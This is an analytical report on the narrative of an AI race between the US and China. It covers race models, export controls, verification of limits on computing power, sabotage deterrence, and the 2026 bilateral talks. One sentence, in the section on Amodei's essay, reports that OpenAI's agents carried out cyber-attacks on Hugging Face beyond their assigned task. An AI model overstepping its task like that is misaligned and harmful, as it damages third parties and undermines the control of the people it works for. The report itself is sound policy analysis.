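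Beijing left Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, which may be the best evidence that the Chinese state is not racing. A government that expected a decisive contest within a few years would have had strong reason to let its developers use the chips. Protecting chipmakers makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition. Outsiders cannot see China's internal deliberations, so a secret programme remains possible. A strong sign of one would be the state starting to assign its best chips to a single developer.

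The American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose cover reads "Winning the Race", with its decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the administration later approved H200 sales too, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Trump's officials also disagree about the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means having the world run on American technology.

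### Who promotes the narrative

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, were among the first to distinguish the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They saw some basis for the narrative, because companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

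Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, later took a harder line in his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", where he argues that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies, and that many of the people promoting the idea of a race with China stand to gain from it. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become true if enough people act on it.

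The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that companies whose success is seen as a national interest can ask for government support, present regulation as a threat to the country and become too strategically important to fail. The institute thinks companies used the race argument mainly to resist regulation until about 2023, and that it has since also helped to justify investment, subsidies and export controls. The export controls hurt some American companies, notably Nvidia, which lost a large market.

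Some individuals also had money at stake. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay, "Situational Awareness", that called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now reported to manage more than $1.5 billion. Someone who believed his forecast would invest in the same things, so the fund does not make him insincere. Transformer accepts that some promoters of the narrative have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder funded two of the research organisations it says shaped the Biden administration's views.

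In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But in January 2025, Axios reported that all its background conversations with Joe Biden's senior officials had returned to the subject of China. Those officials feared that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

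### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how this kind of competition can make teams careless even if they all want to avoid a disaster. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is:

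score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0 and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose.

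Take two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, where *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. What happens depends on what they know:

- Neither team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 2. It would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose complete safety.
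- Each team knows only its own capability. The best choice is then *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half of *c*. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.
- Both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team could reach a score of 1.2 by giving up all its safety. To stay ahead, the stronger team can keep no more than 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the risk is 70 per cent.

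The next table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. Its percentages come from putting values into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Disaster risk, no information | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
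| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk almost by half. The most direct way the race narrative could do harm in the model is by increasing enmity, because it leads each side to see the other's success as a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

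Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk in the first two rows but lowers it in the third, where enmity is moderate and skill matters less. Complete ignorance is always safest, but developers can hardly return to it.

### What a publicised buildout reveals

Governments and companies announce their computing programmes openly, which gives rivals the kind of information that changes behaviour in the model. With *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, a leader that knows every team's capability is less careful than if it knew only its own, provided the follower has more than half the leader's capability. If the follower has less than half, the leader is more careful. For example, a leader at 1.5 that learns its rival is at 0.5 can choose complete safety.

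A buildout announcement reveals planned computing power, which is a poor guide to capability. The model assumes that the teams' information is correct, but a leader could also react to a false report. If the leader in the example thought its rival was at 1.4 instead of 1.2, it would keep only 0.1 of its safety, and the risk would rise from 70 to 90 per cent. Headlines that presented 12 small satellites as a space supercomputer could have this effect if the head of an AI company believed them. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also do harm, by interfering with the trust that teams need to agree to slow down.

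The results depend on the strong assumptions that only being first matters and that precautions only slow a team down. The model also assumes that luck determines capability, so it cannot show whether fear of a rival makes anyone buy more chips. The teams choose once and cannot correct mistakes, and no government oversees them. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant replied that developers need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world, and suggested adding a regulator to the model. Developers have less incentive to cut safety if it helps their product work, and would have less still if a regulator punished carelessness.

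The model's most disputed assumption is that there is a single prize. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the American action plan for describing a contest with one finish line and one winner. If AI is more like electricity, many countries can benefit, and a country loses little by coming second. In that case *e* would be close to 0, and the model would predict little danger. Followers have so far copied leading models within months, which supports this view. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly reply that a lead of a few months could then become permanent.

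### Decisions in which the belief played a part

The export controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of the belief changing policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular. Policymakers came to think China might reach AGI first and use it to gain a strategic advantage, so they tried to slow China down.

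The controls also show how belief in a race could help to create one. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions provoke Chinese countermeasures, which lead to further restrictions. China began pushing for its own chips before 2022, but the controls gave it a much stronger reason to hurry. American officials can then point to the result as proof that China is racing. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the action plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

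The Pentagon's request for AI money also grew, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI, which sell it AI systems, urged it to spend more because of China. But the war in Ukraine, fought with drones, and the release of ChatGPT came in the same years, and either could have raised the budget. The Pentagon still asked for much less than the most worried advisers wanted. In 2021, a government commission led by Schmidt had recommended a fivefold increase.

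The effect on company spending is harder to find. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the need to stay competitive in the race serves to justify projects such as Stargate. However, workers started clearing the land at Abilene eight months before OpenAI's partners appeared at the White House. The race narrative also took hold in Washington in 2017, several years before the current data centre boom. Rivalry between companies and demand from customers explain the timing better. The narrative of a national race probably helped most with permits, land and political goodwill.

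A few researchers have tried to observe the belief's effect directly. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played rival governments. Each side believed that reaching AGI first would bring it enormous power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The players behaved as critics of the race narrative would expect, but no comparison group played without that belief, so the simulation cannot show how much the belief affected their decisions.

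The closest thing to a measurement over time comes from a different field. In *Searching for European Alternatives*, Sarkar (2026) collected 22 cases from 2005 to 2025 in which European public bodies decided to stop using dominant software or file formats, and recorded the reasons they gave. The bodies cited digital sovereignty in one of 15 decisions before 2020 and in six of seven from 2020 on. Yet many of the later decisions led to the same free software that earlier bodies had chosen to save money. The cases are also just those Sarkar happened to find, not a random sample. A new political argument can thus become standard within a few years while the decisions it supports change much less, so a policy that mentions China may not be a result of the race narrative.

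### The race argument against regulation

Companies have often cited China when opposing new rules. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute reports that the arms race was a key argument against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening.

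In its 2025 comments on the federal action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal, including one to let developers train on copyrighted work. Politicians use the argument too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of themes in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings, finds that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and that several senators then made the same link. In a House hearing, a Republican member said that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence".

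It is less clear how often the argument changed the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his veto message mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Sacks later said DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right, but the model came out on the same day, so it can hardly have prompted the decision. In both cases, the companies would have opposed the rules anyway because complying with them costs money. Drafts of the bills and lawmakers' records of why they changed their minds would be much better evidence than speeches.

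People who believe in the race have also supported regulation. Biden's officials, who took the danger of losing to China very seriously, produced the executive order that Trump revoked, and attached clean-energy and security conditions to their support for the industry. Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed rules can strengthen American leadership. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Several states have promised that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule.

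Companies use the race narrative to support opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia wants looser controls and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each policy also suits the company that proposes it.

### The case for staying ahead

The critics' case is strongest against the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, but many people who want America to stay ahead don't rely on that claim. America and China are nuclear-armed rivals with a dangerous dispute over Taiwan, and AI has military uses long before it reaches human level. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports rising defence spending on autonomous systems in several countries, and describes how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea learn from one another's battlefield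 experience. It leaves open whether this is an arms race or ordinary modernisation. It also notes that cheap drones in Ukraine may have favoured defenders, which would make war less attractive.

A country that falls behind may also lose its say over how others use the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology. If only the more careful developers slow down, the others will determine how fast the technology advances.

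Aschenbrenner made the most developed version of this argument. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" so that it could give up part of it to spend extra months on safety at the most dangerous stage, and could negotiate international safety rules on its own terms. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. In it, when both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to complete safety, so a team with a larger lead takes more care.

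Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires too much to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking, although states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Washington would then have to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Such a monopoly of power could also help a dictator take control at home.

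The plan also needs someone who can use the lead. The United States is about four to seven months ahead of China, but several competing companies share that lead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's best model was two points ahead of Google DeepMind's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks at the recent rate of progress. If OpenAI had paused for three months to work on safety, another American company would probably have passed it before any Chinese company did. To use the national lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, which would probably require the kind of regulation that several of them have opposed by citing competition with China.

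## The case for coordination and the talks between the United States and China

The basic case for an agreement between the United States and China is that American companies would find it easier to slow down together if they knew Chinese developers were slowing down too. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. None of the terms reported so far limits computing power, although the most detailed proposals for slowing AI start with such limits.

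### The argument and its premises

The argument for an agreed limit has four premises:

1. More computing power brings dangerous capabilities sooner.
2. Each country builds partly because the other does.
3. Each would prefer a slower pace if the other kept to it.
4. Each can check whether the other is complying.

If all four premises are true, both countries are going faster than they want to, and a limit that each could verify would leave both better off. The premises about computing power, motives and verification are empirical, and so is what a government prefers. But evidence alone can't settle whether a government ought to prefer a slower pace, because that depends on how it weighs a possible disaster against delayed medicines, lost growth and military risk.

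The evidence for a race between the United States and China is weakest on motives. Rivalry between companies explains most American construction better than fear of China does, and Beijing has turned away foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers. An agreement could still be useful, because an American law that slowed only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. Lawmakers might be more willing to pass a limit if China accepted the same one.

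How much checking is needed depends on what a government would do if it trusted the other side completely. Suppose a government values a slow pace in both countries at 4, going fast while the other is slow at 3, a fast pace in both at 2, and being slow while the other is fast at 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side keeps to the limit, the government does better by keeping to it when:

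4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so p > 2/3

This government wants to comply, and inspections only have to make it two-thirds sure of its rival. Now suppose that it values going fast alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then cheat however much it trusted the other side, so inspections have to make cheating fail. If both countries return to a fast pace when inspectors catch it, and *q* is the probability that they do, a government whose rival complies does better by complying too when:

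4 > 5(1 − q) + 2q, so q > 1/3

The values are invented, but they show why the two sides of this debate often fail to address each other's arguments. People who see AI as a shared danger think governments need reassurance, while those who see it as a prize think governments will cheat unless something stops them.

### Why most proposals limit computing power

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas, which researchers can carry across borders, or datasets, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can count chips, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading designs.

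The largest machines are also hard to hide. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, may be possible by 2030. He estimates that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. The power estimate looks low, because even 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 16 gigawatts at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene campus. Very few companies could pay for a machine of either size, so he expects regulators could concentrate on the five or ten largest developers.

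A regulator would ideally limit dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. They know in advance how much compute a training run will use, so a regulator could limit that instead. Compute is an imperfect substitute for capability, however, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

### How inspectors could check compliance

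Inspectors first need a *chip register*, because they cannot tell that chips are missing unless they know how many exist. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number, and its owners record every sale and move. Belfield would add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips, which could include location reporting. The register would not cover chips already sold, including an unknown number smuggled into China. China's chipmakers would also have to report their production.

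The next step is to visit the registered sites, where inspectors can test a sample. If an operator has diverted a share *f* of its chips to a forbidden run, and inspectors test *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one diverted chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a site's chips are diverted, testing about 300 chips chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, however large the site is. This assumes that a test reliably shows what a chip has been doing. One per cent of Abilene is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would take almost ten months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, so inspectors would have time for several visits.

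Satellite images and electricity records can help find unregistered sites. A large data centre needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, and may have its own gas plant, but a small one looks like any other building. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to complete a run in one year at 40 per cent of peak speed, and how much power they would need, including servers, networking and cooling.

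| Training run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.13 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 13 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 40,000 | 63 megawatts |

Power monitoring could help enforce a generous limit on computing, but someone could break a strict limit with hardware that fits in a single room. Images can also mislead, as when Epoch AI initially overcounted at Abilene, even though OpenAI was publicising that site.

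Inspectors also have to find out what registered chips are used for. Belfield proposes that the largest data centres send auditors regular, anonymised reports on their use. He cites Yonadav Shavit's (2023) idea that an auditor could send calculations to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a result in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only that the chip is in use, which protects the operator's secrets but does not show what the chip is computing.

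Shavit also worked out a more informative check. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and the inspector reruns a short stretch of training between two copies to see whether the result matches the later copy. This can confirm that a declared run took place as described. Showing that the same chips did nothing else is harder, and reinforcement learning has made it harder still, because a model in this kind of training spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions.

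### What the checks could miss

Better methods would weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in four years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could do what takes about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP by two-thirds every year, to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years. A hundred H100s could reach that in a year. The limit would be easy to enforce by satellite at first, but enforcement would soon depend almost entirely on the chip register.

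The limit might itself slow improvement in methods. If future discoveries depend on scale as heavily as the transformer did, developers restricted to small runs would make fewer of them, though methods that work at any scale would continue to improve.

Developers could also get round a limit on each building by training across several sites. Chinese network engineers claim to do this with little loss of efficiency, though only on carefully prepared links. Negotiators could respond by limiting each developer's total across all sites. To cheat, a developer would then have to hide several sites and the high-capacity cables between them.

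Computers in orbit are a much smaller problem for now. The Three-Body satellites have so little computing power that an agreement could ignore them. If SpaceX launches anything like the million satellites it has permission for, inspectors will not be able to visit them. Inspectors could still count the chips before launch, and nobody can launch a rocket in secret. After launch, they would have to rely on remote checks of what the chips were doing, which nobody has yet shown to work against someone determined to cheat.

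### Three ways to enforce a limit

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Aaron Scher and three colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²². People could keep using existing models that were safe. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to register them. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold. That threshold is far below current practice. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times that much compute, and Switzerland's Apertus, which is far from the frontier, used nearly seven times as much as the threshold.

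The draft's weakest part is its ban on research that would make superintelligence easier to build. Each government would have to control what its programmers and mathematicians work on, and neither could be confident that the other was doing so. Scher and colleagues include the ban because better methods would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. A supporter could add that few people have the skills for such research, so interviews and protection for whistleblowers would do much to verify compliance. But enforcing the ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

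*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states restrain each other through threats instead of a treaty. Under this scheme, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyber-attacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each state holds back. The scheme allows ordinary development to continue and needs little trust. The paper also proposes that governments track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists.

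Deterrence works only if each side can recognise the forbidden act in time. A bid for dominance could consist of thousands of experiments in data centres that also serve customers, rather than one enormous training run, and steady progress would give a rival no clear moment to act. A government might also attack because of an exaggerated announcement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states can already sabotage each other's data centres, so the danger exists whether or not anyone plans for it, and that clear rules about escalation would reduce it. They add that sabotage need not be certain to work, because a state would hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rivals might destroy. That may deter a cautious leader, but one who thinks a rival is months from permanent dominance could conclude that attacking first is safer.

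Belfield would use access to chips to reward compliance. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check national regulators. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulators, an arrangement Belfield compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in a joint project with private companies, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

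This gives many countries a strong reason to join, because they depend on American chips. China has less and less reason to, since its companies make their own chips and Beijing has kept out many of the American ones they were allowed to buy. An allied project could also convince China that it was in a race, even if the project's members wanted to be careful. Belfield answers that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or state, and that each step is worth taking even without the next. In 2024 he could also cite an American order that used a compute threshold for extra scrutiny, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

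The ban on large training runs would let Chinese developers catch up as far as the limit, but the United States would keep far more chips on which to run copies of its models. Belfield's scheme would keep the best chips with America's allies until others accepted inspection. China would therefore have more reason to accept the ban, while the United States would have more reason to accept Belfield's scheme. An agreement acceptable to both would probably have to cover the number of chips as well as the size of training runs.

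### The call from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the 1,134 who had signed at launch. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day.

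Some coverage overstated the request. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) described it as a call to slow development until people could be sure of controlling the models, but the passage it quotes says that society "may need the option to buy time". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately describes it as a request for tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories asked for something close to the verification methods above, but did not ask anyone to use them yet.

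In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though progress "will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he called for this because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyber-attacks on the company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task.

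Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees so they could check its training and safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with others, including China. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

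Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. But the American lead over China is only months, so American companies would lose it if they delayed by a year and Chinese companies did not. Amodei would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States, so he supports tighter controls on chips and on distillation of American models.

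In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the contest it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that keep everyone in their present positions. The outside evaluators partly answer this objection, if they are independent. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, sets out principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replied that Anthropic's standards remain far too low and that the company pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself.

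### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. The two governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official texts quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

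The channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent in one country attacked networks in the other, because both governments would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This term comes closest to technical cooperation on safety. Shared tests could eventually help inspectors, but comparing methods is far easier than letting foreigners into a data centre.

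Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry says that AI should remain under human control but does not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, then said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

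Joe Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, so it is vaguer. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments specified which decisions people must make. In that case, human involvement might not change any decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

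No reported term from either meeting limits the number of chips a country may own, the size of its data centres or the size of a training run. The only new restriction on computing power that month was the rule on remote access that the United States imposed on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Why both governments reject a slowdown

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written after the September visit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent says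 that American laboratories must also stay ahead for security reasons, because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, some of which he says attackers are already using.

Beijing's objection is that a slowdown would fix China in second place. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The commentary identifies a real difficulty, though it is not a government position. Amodei called for a slower pace and tighter chip controls in the same essay, so Chinese readers had good reason to doubt that he was offering equal terms. The remote-access rule has probably strengthened that doubt. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for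 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

These statements are only moderate evidence against the premise that both countries would prefer a slower pace, because neither government has had to respond to a verified limit that also bound its rival, and a government that expects to negotiate gains little by sounding eager. Xi has said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks, and Trump favours minimal safeguards. Both positions are compatible with an agreement on testing or incidents, but neither is a commitment to build less.

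### After the Shenzhen meeting

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules in the week of the summit, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In the United States, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

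Contacts between the two armed forces have grown. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. An agreement that let foreign inspectors test chips would be much harder to negotiate.

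Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement after meeting in Shenzhen. The Korea Times lists its subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts. As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet within days at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting that year. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
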